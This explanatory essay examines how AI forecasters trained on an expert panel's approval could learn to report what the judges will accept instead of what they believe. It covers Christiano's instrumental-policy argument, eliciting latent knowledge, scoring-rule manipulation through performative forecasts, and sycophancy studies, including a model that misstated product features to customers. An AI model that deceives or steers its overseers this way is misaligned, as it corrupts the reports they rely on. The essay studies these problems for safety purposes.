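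If the AI predicts the panel's judgments well, it also saves the panel's time, because the agency can get a predicted judgment on every proposal and convene the panel for only a few. Amplification relies on the same idea when developers train each new assistant. But the agency's AI is now predicting the panel's judgments, though the agency wanted to know about patients.

### Quick, deliberated and later judgments

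The AI could learn to predict the judgment the panel would make quickly today, after long study and deliberation, or later with more evidence.

A panellist can read a summary and give a probability within thirty seconds, so the developer can check the AI's prediction of that judgment at once. Ten thousand such judgments take about 83 hours of work. But the AI will learn to reproduce whatever influences these quick judgments, including a confident tone and the arithmetic slips that Tetlock's forecasters made over long periods. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of video recommendations, which depend heavily on clicks and likes. A lecture can seem useful at first glance even though careful research would show that it is full of mistakes. According to slides about the project, *Predicting Human Deliberative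 Judgments*, optimising for quick judgments may at first serve people's slower judgments well but will eventually diverge from them.

Deliberated judgments take far longer to collect. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* suggests that a single one could take five hours. At that rate, 10,000 would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. The agency can check the AI's predictions only on proposals that the panel studies. Even then, it observes what the panel thinks after a week, which may not be what it would think after a year. Deliberation should remove careless errors, but the AI will still inherit errors that all the panellists share. There may also be no single answer to predict, since the two groups in the eight-week collaboration on AI risk disagreed about as much afterward as before.

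To check a prediction of a later judgment, the agency has to wait. In return, new evidence pulls the panel towards the truth. Suppose the AI correctly gives the immune programme a 10% chance of success and the panel gives it 2%. If both read the pilot study as in the earlier example, the panel will say 5.8% after an encouraging pilot and 1.0% after a disappointing one. The AI thinks an encouraging pilot has a 24% chance, so it expects the panel to say

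$$0.24 \times 5.8\% + 0.76 \times 1.0\% \approx 2.2\%$$

on average. Now suppose that a large trial follows instead, with a positive result for 90% of eventual successes and only 1% of failures. A positive trial would take the panel from 2% to about 65%, and a negative one would take it to 0.2%. The AI gives the positive result a 9.9% chance, so its best prediction of the panel's view rises to 6.6%.

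| What the AI has to predict | Its best answer |
|---|---|
| The panel's view today | 2% |
| The panel's view after the pilot | 2.2% |
| The panel's view after the large trial | 6.6% |
| Whether the programme succeeds | 10% |

The more decisive the evidence, the less the panel's starting opinion matters, but a trial that decisive might take ten years. The agency could shorten the wait by having the AI predict what one panel will predict about a later panel's view, but errors can pass from one prediction to the next.

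### What the score rewards

The effect on the AI's incentives is easiest to see with a single forecast. The AI believes that an event has a probability of 0.3 and expects the panel to say 0.6. Developers score its report $p$ by the squared distance from the panel's answer $J$. The AI's expected penalty is

$$(p - 0.6)^2 + \text{Var}(J)$$

where $\text{Var}(J)$ measures how uncertain the AI is about the panel's answer. The report doesn't affect that term, so the best report is 0.6. A report of 0.3 would add 0.09 to the expected penalty.

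The scoring rule works correctly here, because it still rewards the AI for stating its honest expectation of the quantity that developers score. 0.6 is a correct answer to "What will the panel say?", and the mistake comes when somebody at the agency reads it as the chance that the event will happen.

Developers could score some of the questions by their outcomes. If they do this for a share $s$ and the AI can't tell which questions these are, its best report is a weighted average of what it expects from the panel and what it believes:

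$$p = (1 - s) \times 0.6 + s \times 0.3$$

With a tenth of the questions scored by outcome, this gives 0.57, which is hardly an improvement. To bring the report down to 0.35, developers would have to score about 83% of the questions by outcome, or still score only a tenth that way but give each of those questions 45 times the weight of the others.

Even this correction disappears if the AI can tell which questions will be scored against outcomes. It then scores best by answering 0.3 on those questions and 0.6 on the rest. Twenty-year questions are easy to recognise because they contain the date, and removing the date would change the question. The AI could build an excellent record on short-term outcomes while its answers about 2046 followed the panel completely. An AI that did this while its own knowledge implied 0.3 would be following what Christiano calls an instrumental policy, giving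 whatever answers score best in training.

The AI could learn to predict the panel's judgments instead of outcomes without understanding how it is scored, because training on long-run questions would reinforce answers close to the panel's.

When the AI and the panel agree, it makes no difference whether the AI predicts the outcome or the panel's judgment. The agency loses information only when they disagree and the AI is right, which is when an AI adviser would help the agency most.

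### An early attempt to predict slow judgments

Evans and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, wanted to know whether quick judgments could help a model predict slow ones. If so, developers could collect many quick judgments and only a few slow ones.

The researchers gave volunteers two kinds of task and collected about 26,500 judgments in all. In the first, people estimated the probability that a quantity was above or below some figure, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They answered within 15 seconds, could revise their answer during the next 60, and then had another 180 to give a final one. In the second, they judged whether a politician's statement was true and could search the web, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

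They then trained several algorithms to predict a particular person's slow judgment. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better). The best algorithm pooled everybody's judgments of the same question and ignored who had made them.

| Prediction of a person's slow judgment | Political statements | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Pooling algorithm, all slow judgments in its training data | 0.123 | 0.098 |
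| Pooling algorithm, about 3% of them | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| People's average answer to true or false statements | 0.112 | 0.111 |

A predictor that was given the true answers and reported them with full confidence did much worse than one that always answered 50%, because the target was people's judgments, and people were often unsure or mistaken. The last row shows a predictor that also had the true answers but gave the probability people typically assign to true statements or to false ones. On the estimation questions, the pooling algorithm beat this predictor when the algorithm had all the slow judgments, so other people's answers predicted someone's judgment better than the truth did. Having the true answers helped more on the political statements. People could look those up, and a model that could also check facts would presumably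 have predicted their judgments better.

Evans and colleagues tested the pooling algorithm after removing all but about 3% of the slow judgments from the training data. On the estimation questions, it kept roughly 60% of its advantage over always answering 50%, and on the political statements it kept about 70%. This seems promising for cases where few deliberated judgments are available, but they warn that their dataset is probably a poor test, because the slow judgments differed less from the quick ones than they had hoped. The longest judgment took eight minutes, and a panel that studies a research programme for a week may change its mind much more.

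Half the participants also answered five questions or fewer on each task, so the algorithms couldn't learn much about individuals. The researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally accurate. Their models made almost no use of the text of the questions, because each task had fewer than 2,500. A model that depends on other people's answers to the same question can't predict a judgment about a proposal that nobody has read. Language models have since become much better at this kind of task because they can read the proposal.

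### Predicting one researcher's conclusions

In a study from the following year, people made the predictions. Part 2 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes how Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on each claim and gave a first estimate of how likely it was to be true, as a range of probabilities. Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

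The forecasters didn't know which of the ten claims she would study. The organisers picked eight at random, and she spent six hours on them. The numbers were small, but the design matters because it gives forecasters a reason to take every claim seriously even if the judge will look at only a few. Suppose the agency has 500 proposals and 1,000 hours of its panel's time. The panel could spend two hours on each proposal, or 40 hours on each of 25 randomly chosen ones while the AI predicts what the panel would conclude about all 500.

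The study scored each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to Van Nostrand's eventual answer, so a perfect score is zero. The forecasters' average prediction scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that then happens. Her own three-minute estimates scored about −4, comparable to giving such an event 5%. The forecasters predicted her researched view much better than her own first impression did.

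However, a prediction from the whole group cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Part 1 estimates that the forecasts provided about 73% as much value per unit of cost as her research, which implies that they supplied nearly 90% as much information. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a smaller group might have been better value. The comparison would also be different for an AI, since each additional prediction would cost very little.

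The result depended heavily on who was predicting. The organisers repeated the exercise with workers from an online platform, whose predictions were on average further from the judge's conclusions than her own first estimates. These workers had less time and didn't know who she was, so they couldn't read her earlier work to learn how she thinks. Predictions of her conclusions were also poor in two earlier pilots, which had about a tenth of the forecasting effort.

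Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources and arguments before judging, although the organisers had removed the forecasters' probabilities. If the forecasters all found the same article, it could have moved their predictions and her conclusion in the same direction, and they would have looked accurate whether or not the article was right. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* considers a judge who starts from everything the predictors have written. This makes judging faster, but if the judge adds nothing to that material, she can only test whether the predictors drew the expected conclusion from it.

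The agency should worry most about the assumption behind the 73%, which is that Van Nostrand was an unbiased judge. The organisers took the average of her final estimate as the truth. The study is therefore evidence that people can predict a careful researcher's judgments, but it did not test whether she was right. She seems to have been consistent, since her answers changed little when she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later. But her answers would also have changed little if she had a stable bias.

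A reader pointed out that when forecasters are rewarded for predicting a judge's judgments, one who thinks the judge is systematically biased gets no reward for saying so. The forecaster does best by predicting the bias accurately and not reporting it, whereas an ordinary employer could reward the warning.

Part 1 raises another problem, using the example of an investor who rejects 99 of every 100 start-ups. A forecaster who always predicts rejection will be right 99% of the time but will miss the one investment that matters. A research funder faces much the same problem if most of its benefit comes from a few unusual programmes. The agency would have to check how well its AI predicts which few proposals the panel will be enthusiastic about, and a random sample of 25 might not contain any.

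### Language models as substitute judges

Developers now routinely use language models in place of human raters, usually to grade the output of other models. They often justify this by comparing the model's ratings with people's on a small sample, then using the model alone if the two agree often enough. This is risky because a high rate of agreement can hide errors that all go the same way. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to correct for the systematic errors that such judges can make.

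One way is to measure how often the model makes each kind of mistake. Suppose the AI predicts that the panel would approve 30% of the agency's proposals. On a sample that the panel has also judged, the AI predicted approval for 80% of the proposals that the panel approved and for 10% of those it rejected. The share that the panel would really approve is then about

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} \approx 29\%$$

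The other method, prediction-powered inference, also works with scores. The AI predicts the panel's score for all 1,000 proposals, and the average is 0.40. The panel then studies 50 of them, chosen at random, and scores them on average 0.06 lower than the AI predicted, so the corrected average is 0.34. If the AI's errors vary half as much as the panel's scores, this estimate is nearly twice as precise as one from the 50 judgments alone. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that divides the items into groups. This could help if, for instance, the AI predicts the panel's scores well for blood-pressure drugs but badly for immune ageing.

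Both methods correct averages, so the agency can use them to estimate how generous its panel would be overall, but not to identify which individual predictions are wrong. Both also treat the panel's judgments as the truth, so if the panel underrates slow research, the corrected figures will have the same bias.

Language models seem to predict people's considered evaluations better for some material than for others. The blogger philosophybear had an AI predict how readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten would rate the entries in its book review contest. The AI's ranking correlated with the readers' ranking at 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. That is a close match for a test that took one day to set up. But the readers were judging finished essays, with all the evidence on the page, and the AI would have had an advantage if its training data included discussion of the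 contest.

Research proposals contain much less of the relevant evidence. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* mentions a pilot in which Metaculus and the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, had people forecast the expected value of research projects. A lack of detail in the proposals about plans, methods and preliminary work hindered the exercise. An AI could still learn to predict a panel's judgment of a vague proposal, perhaps from the applicants' reputations, without learning anything about whether the research will work.

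### How closely AI forecasts already follow human opinion

Developers sometimes build human opinion into AI forecasters on purpose. Zou and colleagues proposed training on the crowd's forecast when a question had no outcome yet. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the crowd's forecasts even for questions that had resolved. They had language models produce 73,632 forecasts with explanations and kept those more accurate than the crowd's. Then they discarded any forecast more than 0.15 away from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's before training.

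Suppose the crowd gave an event a probability of 0.6 and it didn't happen. A forecast of 0.3 would have been much better, but the procedure would have discarded it. It would have kept a forecast of 0.45 and turned it into a training target of 0.525. No target could be more than 0.075 away from the crowd's forecast, however wrong the crowd was.

Halawi and colleagues had a sensible reason to train only on forecasts close to the crowd's. Keeping every forecast that beat the crowd would have favoured extreme ones that happened to be right, making the model overconfident. The crowd was also more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.149 on the test questions against 0.179 for their finished system. But the method teaches a model to stay near human opinion even on questions where human opinion is poor.

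The system worked from the question and summaries of news articles, without seeing the crowd's forecast. When the researchers averaged the two forecasts, giving the crowd's four times the weight, the result scored slightly better than the crowd alone, 0.146 compared with 0.149. A perfect copy of the crowd's forecast could not have improved the score, so the system probably had a little information that the crowd lacked, or at least made different errors. The models were from 2023, though, and the questions took an average of 42 days to resolve.

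Newer systems often receive human forecasts directly, such as the market prices on ForecastBench. When Dominus checked, none of these systems had reliably beaten those prices. An AI that gives a sensible answer after being given a market price may have contributed very little itself.

An AI probably relies more on human opinion when it predicts distant events, because it has less other evidence to use. A forecast about next month can use last week's figures, but much of what people have written about 2046 is itself prediction. Talkie's old-fashioned picture of 2026 and the similar human and AI estimates for colds in 2040 are both consistent with AI systems repeating what people think. But people and AI systems may also be reasoning from the same evidence in the same way, so neither example shows how much the systems copy.

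Researchers could separate these explanations by giving an AI the same long-run question several times and changing only the human forecast that comes with it. If raising that forecast from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the AI's answer from 0.25 to 0.55, the AI is giving the forecast about 75% of the weight. Researchers could then test whether this weight grows as the date in the question moves from next month to 2046. Opinions the model absorbed during training would be harder to vary, but researchers could train otherwise identical small models with and without texts that contain long-range predictions.

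### When a predicted judgment adds knowledge

An AI that only predicts people can still be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose panellists' estimates scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that developers train on individual estimates with squared error does best by predicting the average, so most of the scatter disappears. What remains is the error of the average itself:

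$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

If the average is off by 0.05, a single panellist has an expected squared error of $0.0025 + 0.04 = 0.0425$. A model that predicts the average perfectly has an error of 0.0025, which is over 90% less. If the average is off by 0.3, as in the example where the panel says 0.6 and the right answer is 0.3, the error falls only from 0.13 to 0.09, and training on a thousand more panellists would not reduce the error further.

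A model can also pool what different judges know. The immunologist on the panel may spot a flaw in the mouse experiments, and the economist may know that health services rarely pay for treatments of this kind. An AI that has learned from both can apply both lessons to a proposal that neither has time to read. The combined assessment is new to the agency, although someone on the panel already knew each part of it.

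The AI is still limited by its overseer's judgment, because using its own knowledge improves its score only as far as the panel would come to accept that knowledge. The agency could let the AI show the panel its evidence first, as in amplification and debate, which would change the judgment it has to predict. But the AI could then also raise its score by persuading the panel to agree with its prediction. In the generalist-research study, the organisers hid the forecasters' numbers from Van Nostrand, presumably to prevent this kind of influence.

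Predicting judgments suits the agency's choices about values better. No outcome will settle those choices, so the panel's deliberated judgment isn't a substitute for a later measurement. Evans and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require questions to have objective answers. A panel could spend a month on a few such choices, and an AI could predict how the same people would decide the hundreds they don't have time to consider. The agency would still have to choose whose judgment to predict.

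For questions of fact, Part 1 of the generalist-research study suggests asking forecasters for two numbers, their prediction of the judge's answer and their own belief. Someone who predicts the judge accurately and still disagrees may know something the judge doesn't. The agency could ask its AI for both numbers and send the panel the proposals where the two numbers differ most. On twenty-year questions, though, only the AI's prediction of the panel's answer would ever get a score, so the panel would have to look for the AI's reasons and judge those.

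## Would such an AI report what it believes or what the judges will accept?

An agency that asks the AI for both its own belief and the panel's likely answer may still not learn what the AI believes. If the reward depends on what the panel thinks of the stated belief, the AI gains by stating a belief that the panel finds credible. In his 2020 essay on inaccessible information, Christiano argued that training may well produce a model that does this, and that people could not detect the problem from the model's good scores.

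### Three models that training could produce

The argument starts with a model, M, that reports only facts people can check. The agency's M would forecast next month's drug approvals and what the panel will say about a proposal, but it wouldn't report what it has learned about why medical research succeeds or fails. Another model, M\*, uses everything M has learned and also reports the part people can't check. If M's knowledge implies that the immune programme has a 10% chance of success, M\* reports 10%.

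The agency wants M\*, but M\* needs extra machinery to turn M's internal representations into answers. That makes it more complex, so training that favours simple models will produce M unless developers also penalise M. This looks easy to do. They can require correct answers to checkable questions and at least plausible, consistent answers to all others. M\* passes this test, while M fails because it gives no credible answers about 2046.

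Unfortunately, the instrumental policy also passes. A model that follows it replaces each question with the question of which answer will most please the people training it. M's machinery can already answer that question, because people's reactions can be checked. If the panel will be happiest with 2% for the immune programme, the model outputs 2%.

A little algebra shows why this policy scores so well. Write $L(y)$ for the penalty that an answer $y$ will receive in training and $\hat L(y)$ for the model's estimate of it. The instrumental policy gives the answer $y_I$ with the lowest estimated penalty. If the estimates are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, then for the honest answer $y_H$

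$$L(y_I) \le \hat L(y_I) + \varepsilon \le \hat L(y_H) + \varepsilon \le L(y_H) + 2\varepsilon$$

A weak model has a large $\varepsilon$ and may misjudge what the panel wants, scoring worse than an honest model would. As it learns more about the panel and the training process, $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, and the instrumental policy does at least as well as honesty on every question. Christiano expected this to be true by the time models reach human level.

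When the truth looks slightly wrong to the panel, the instrumental policy scores better than M\*. If the panel never makes such mistakes, the two score equally, and developers have little control over which one they get. Simplicity may then favour the instrumental policy, since it needs only a rule for substituting one question for another, while M\* has to translate many kinds of knowledge into words. Christiano allowed that consistency checks complicate this, because keeping false answers consistent is difficult, but he thought the basic argument was solid. The argument shows that a good score is no evidence against the instrumental policy, but it doesn't prove that training will find that policy.

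### Christiano's possible ways out

A weak model probably can't work out what the panel wants to hear, so it may simply report what it has learned. If each later model differs only slightly from the one before, straightforward answers might persist, because switching to strategic ones would be a sudden change. Christiano was wary of relying on this because he found such approaches brittle and thought people tend to be optimistic about them before anyone can test them. He had more hope for using each model to check its successor's behaviour. The agency could use last year's adviser to check whether this year's answers have moved towards the panel's opinions without new evidence.

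Developers might also look inside the model. They would only need to understand it well enough to tell whether an answer about 2046 comes from its knowledge of medicine or of the panel. In 2020 Christiano knew of no concrete proposal for doing this, but he saw no clear obstacle to it.

Work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, has since taken a small step toward this. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three small models on pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user's stated opinion and one disagreeing. They used the difference to compute a direction in each model's internal state, and could make the model agree more or less by pushing the state along or against that direction. So agreement can leave a trace that researchers can find and use. But the agency needs to detect a gap between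 what its AI has concluded and what it reports, and a trace of agreement doesn't establish one, because an AI that says 2% because its evidence supports 2% also agrees with the panel.

Strategic answers also seem to take more computation, since the model has to work out both what is true and what to say about it. If honest answers scored just as well, a model under pressure to save computation might skip the second step. Christiano didn't see how to exploit this on its own. Developers rely on training to find simple models, some of which are slow to run, and he thought that favouring fast models instead would produce less capable ones. He also didn't want to depend on keeping a model ignorant of its training, because that is likely to stop working as models improve.

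### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this question into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an imaginary vault. An AI protects a diamond in the vault by choosing plans that look good in the camera footage a prediction model predicts. Some of those plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the prediction model must somehow represent the tampering. The problem is to train an added component, called the reporter, to reveal the tampering when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

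Developers can train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, but two different kinds of reporter give the same answers on those cases. A direct translator reports what the prediction model has inferred, in terms people understand. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people, which happens after training is over. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their errors.

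Christiano and colleagues tried adding penalties to make the human simulator score worse, then looked for a conceivable case in which each penalty would fail.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simulating people requires a whole model of how they reason | The prediction model is so large and detailed that translating it is even more complex |
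| Computation | The translator can reuse what the prediction model has already worked out | The training questions are easy enough that simulating a person is cheap |
| Reliance on the final predicted video | The translator can answer once the prediction model has inferred the theft | A thief first makes sure that nobody will ever notice, so what people will believe is settled before the theft |

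"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes its case against penalising computation as the least conclusive, since harder training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage. The paper looks for a method that would work in the worst case, so the failures it describes are conceivable but not necessarily likely, and an imperfect penalty might still do well in practice.

They suggest dealing with mislabelled cases by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. The agency's panel would then penalise an answer of 10% only if it was sure that 2% was closer. This would remove much of the pressure to copy the panel, though a panel confident in a shared mistake would still penalise honest answers.

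Long-run forecasts are hard for this approach. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts the distant future from principles about society that never refer to what individual people want or believe. Translating those principles into human terms might be much harder than predicting what a person would say. The agency also has no training cases from 2046 with known outcomes, so its reporter would have to learn to answer honestly on other questions and then do the same for forecasts. Even a perfect reporter would only give the agency the AI's forecast, which could still be wrong.

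### Judging before or after the fact

The panel can judge a recommendation before anyone acts on it, or leave the judgment to people who look back on it later. Later judges would have much more evidence, since by 2046 they would know whether the treatment worked and what it cost. But the programme would also have had twenty years to affect the judges as well as the patients.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible shows someone a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. If the viewer's later opinion is the standard, showing the advertisement was an excellent choice. The viewer may be unable to find anything wrong with the reasoning that led to this opinion, so training an AI on such opinions does not reward it for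 warning anyone.

Christiano and colleagues propose averaging the judgments of all the people the viewer might have become after seeing different advertisements. This doesn't require anyone to understand how the manipulation works. Before seeing any advertisement, the viewer would have been indifferent among thousands of them, and almost all of those possible people think little of paperclips, so they outweigh the one who saw the chosen advertisement. But the average can mislead too. If breathing most possible mixtures of gases slowly drove people mad in ways nobody could detect, the average would mostly reflect the judgments of mad people. They would therefore give extra weight to conditions like those people are used to. They also suggest that a future should be evaluated by people who don't live in it, so that an AI can't raise its score by making the inhabitants easy to please.

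This could happen to the agency without anyone intending it. Twenty years of funding would create institutes, careers and patients' groups devoted to immune ageing, and some of the people involved would probably sit on the panel in 2046. They might value the programme highly because they had learned how much it helps, or because it had shaped their values. An AI rewarded for their approval would get the same reward in either case.

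A panel that judges the programme in foresight, before it starts, can't have been influenced by it. MONA relies on foresight for a similar reason. But this protection weakens if the panel can't make sense of the predicted future. The panel may then judge by whether people in 2046 are expected to be satisfied, and the programme will have altered those people's opinions.

Foresight also fails when the AI's advice shapes what the judge expects. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models to advise simulated customers, for instance on which of three products to buy. Only the model could see a table of the products' features. The researchers scored the customer's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that lacked what the customer needed, and up to 1 for a suitable product at a good price. When they trained a model on satisfaction ratings given right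 after the conversation, the ratings rose steadily while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the model claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, but neither did.

The researchers then let the judge see a simulated result of the purchase before giving a rating. Ratings and real benefit now rose together, and in the television example the model correctly said that none of the options had 8K resolution. Another language model played both customer and judge in training, but the models trained with simulated hindsight also served people better in an online study.

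Hindsight caused the problem in the advertisement example and fixed it in the shopping example, but in both the problem came from an AI that could influence the judge's view of what was being judged. Liang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the simulated result independent of what the adviser told the customer. The agency could do the same by showing its panel simulated versions of 2046 that its AI adviser had no part in producing. This would remove one reward for overselling a programme. But the simulations would be untested twenty-year forecasts, whereas in the shopping example the table of features settled what each product could do.

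### Forecasts that change the judgment they predict

An AI can also influence the judges through its prediction of their judgment, if they read it before they decide. Proper scoring rules assume that predictions don't affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when they do. Let $f(p)$ be the probability of an event after the forecaster reports $p$. The paper counts a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that $f(p) = p$, so the report is still right after people have reacted to it.

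Suppose the AI forecasts whether the panel will approve the immune programme, and every ten percentage points in the forecast move the chance of approval by four:

$$f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4\,(p - 0.6)$$

The only fixed point is 60%, with an expected Brier penalty of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If the AI reports 80%, the chance of approval rises to 68%, and the expected penalty is

$$(0.8 - 0.68)^2 + 0.68 \times 0.32 = 0.232$$

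The AI scores best by reporting 80%, which is 12 points too high. It loses a little for inaccuracy but gains more because the panel has become easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards a dishonest report in some situations, even when only one honest report exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. The error has a limit that depends on how much influence the forecast has. For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, the limit is half the slope of $f$, or 20 points in the example.

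For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as anyone likes. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and a model trained with it might forecast badly where the reward is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In a simulation of 948 random cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away (in straight-line distance) from the probabilities it led to. These are toy cases, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the error to expect in practice.

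Even an honest forecaster can have several forecasts to choose from. In their example of a newspaper that forecasts a run on a bank, readers' reactions make 10%, 60% and 90% all honest forecasts, because publishing any of them would make the chance of a run match it. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to choose 10% over 90%, even though the bank would probably survive only with the lower forecast. If the agency's panel trusted the AI so much that the chance of approval always equalled the forecast, every forecast would be honest, and the AI would get a perfect score by announcing either 0% or 100%.

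One remedy is to treat the panel's reaction as fixed during each training update, so the AI gets no credit for changing it. Under suitable conditions, repeating these updates leads to a fixed point without rewarding the AI for steering towards any particular one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation within its model of yes-or-no forecasts.

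*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes another remedy, which is to ask for conditional forecasts. A forecast of many COVID-19 cases may prove wrong because it leads a government to impose distancing, and a forecast of few cases may prove wrong because it leads the government to do nothing. Separate forecasts of cases with distancing and without it can both be right. The agency could likewise ask how each programme would turn out if funded. The forecast would not change the answer, as long as it affects patients only through the funding decision.

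Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scoring rules still fail here in general. Suppose the AI will be scored on whether the funded programme succeeds. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.09 for the immune programme, which has a 10% chance of success, and 0.16 for the blood-pressure programme, which has an 80% chance. The AI can therefore expect a lower penalty if the agency funds the immune programme, and it can make that more likely by giving the blood-pressure programme a 5% chance. The agency would then never fund the blood-pressure programme, so nobody would score the false forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe scoring rules that avoid this problem, for example by tying the forecaster's score to the decision-maker's results. But these rules need outcomes, which the agency won't have until 2046.

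### What training on approval has done so far

Researchers can measure sycophancy easily when they know the right answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answers correctly. The user then objects, for example by telling the model that it is wrong and should admit its mistake. The models often change their correct answers, even though the objection contains no new information.

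Training on human approval looks like an obvious cause, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it would be. In the simplest case, a share $a$ of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and each of these earns $g$ more reward than an answer that corrects it. If $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes for reward, the share afterwards is

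$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{\beta g}}{a\,e^{\beta g} + 1 - a}$$

With $a = 30\%$, the share rises to 41% when $\beta g = 0.5$ and to 76% when $\beta g = 2$. For a model that is nearly certain of the truth and agrees only 1% of the time, the share rises only to 7% even when $\beta g = 2$. If this is right, the agency has more reason to worry about long-run questions than short-run ones, because a model can rarely be certain about 2046 and could give either answer. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that models' behaviour shifted as a result.

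The reward gap $g$ may often be small, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between AI answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, though ties were the most common result in all three. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in one collection and −2.3 in another, so the preference depends a lot on who judges and what they are asked to do.

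Yang and colleagues traced sycophancy through the training of their three models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Even before being taught to follow instructions, the models sided with the user's stated opinion about 72% of the time when offered two options. After training on example answers, the figure was 80% to 92%, and in the finished models it was 92% to 94%. Across three tests and three models, the stage that uses preferences between answers raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence that approval isn't the only source of sycophancy, at least in small models. Approval could still have had an effect earlier in training, if developers chose the example answers for their appeal to people.

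Information about its judges can also make a model more likely to agree with them when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The panellists' published views and past decisions would give the agency's AI plenty of material for such a profile.

None of these studies scored long-run forecasts, and sycophancy doesn't establish that a model follows the instrumental policy. A model may agree with people because it learned from text in which people agree with each other, without working out what will score best. The shopping experiment is stronger evidence, because the model was given the correct features and learned to misstate them. But a small model could learn even this as a habit of promising customers what they ask for.

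The agency would get unreliable forecasts either way, but the difference matters for testing. A habit of agreeing should appear on questions with known answers, where developers can measure it and train against it. A model following the instrumental policy would answer those questions honestly if it could tell that somebody would check them, so a good result on a sycophancy test would be weak evidence that its answers about 2046 were honest.

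Developers could learn more by training a model on judges' approval of one-month forecasts while keeping the outcomes out of training. Once the outcomes are known, they could check whether the model gave the same wrong answers as the judges. They would also need to test whether the model could have answered those questions correctly, perhaps by training an identical copy on outcomes instead. If the copy got them right and the approval-trained model repeated the judges' mistakes, that would be direct evidence of the failure the agency fears, though only for one-month forecasts.

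## Can forecasts be scored before the outcome is known?

Scoring forecasts by human approval rewards an AI for saying what its judges find credible, and scoring them by outcomes takes too long. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that are available early and don't depend on anyone liking the answer. Such a score might compare a forecast with other people's forecasts, the same forecaster's answers to related questions, a later forecast, or an early measurement that usually correlates with the final outcome, but each of these comparisons misses some kinds of error.

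### Agreement with other forecasters

The simplest scheme rewards two people for giving the same answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) illustrates its weakness with a game in which two players label the same picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other player will does better by answering "lynx", so the organisers don't learn that this player recognised the species.

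*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate, and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth has a reason to do the same. Large teams also make it worthwhile to use obscure evidence, because someone on the other team is likely to find it too. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

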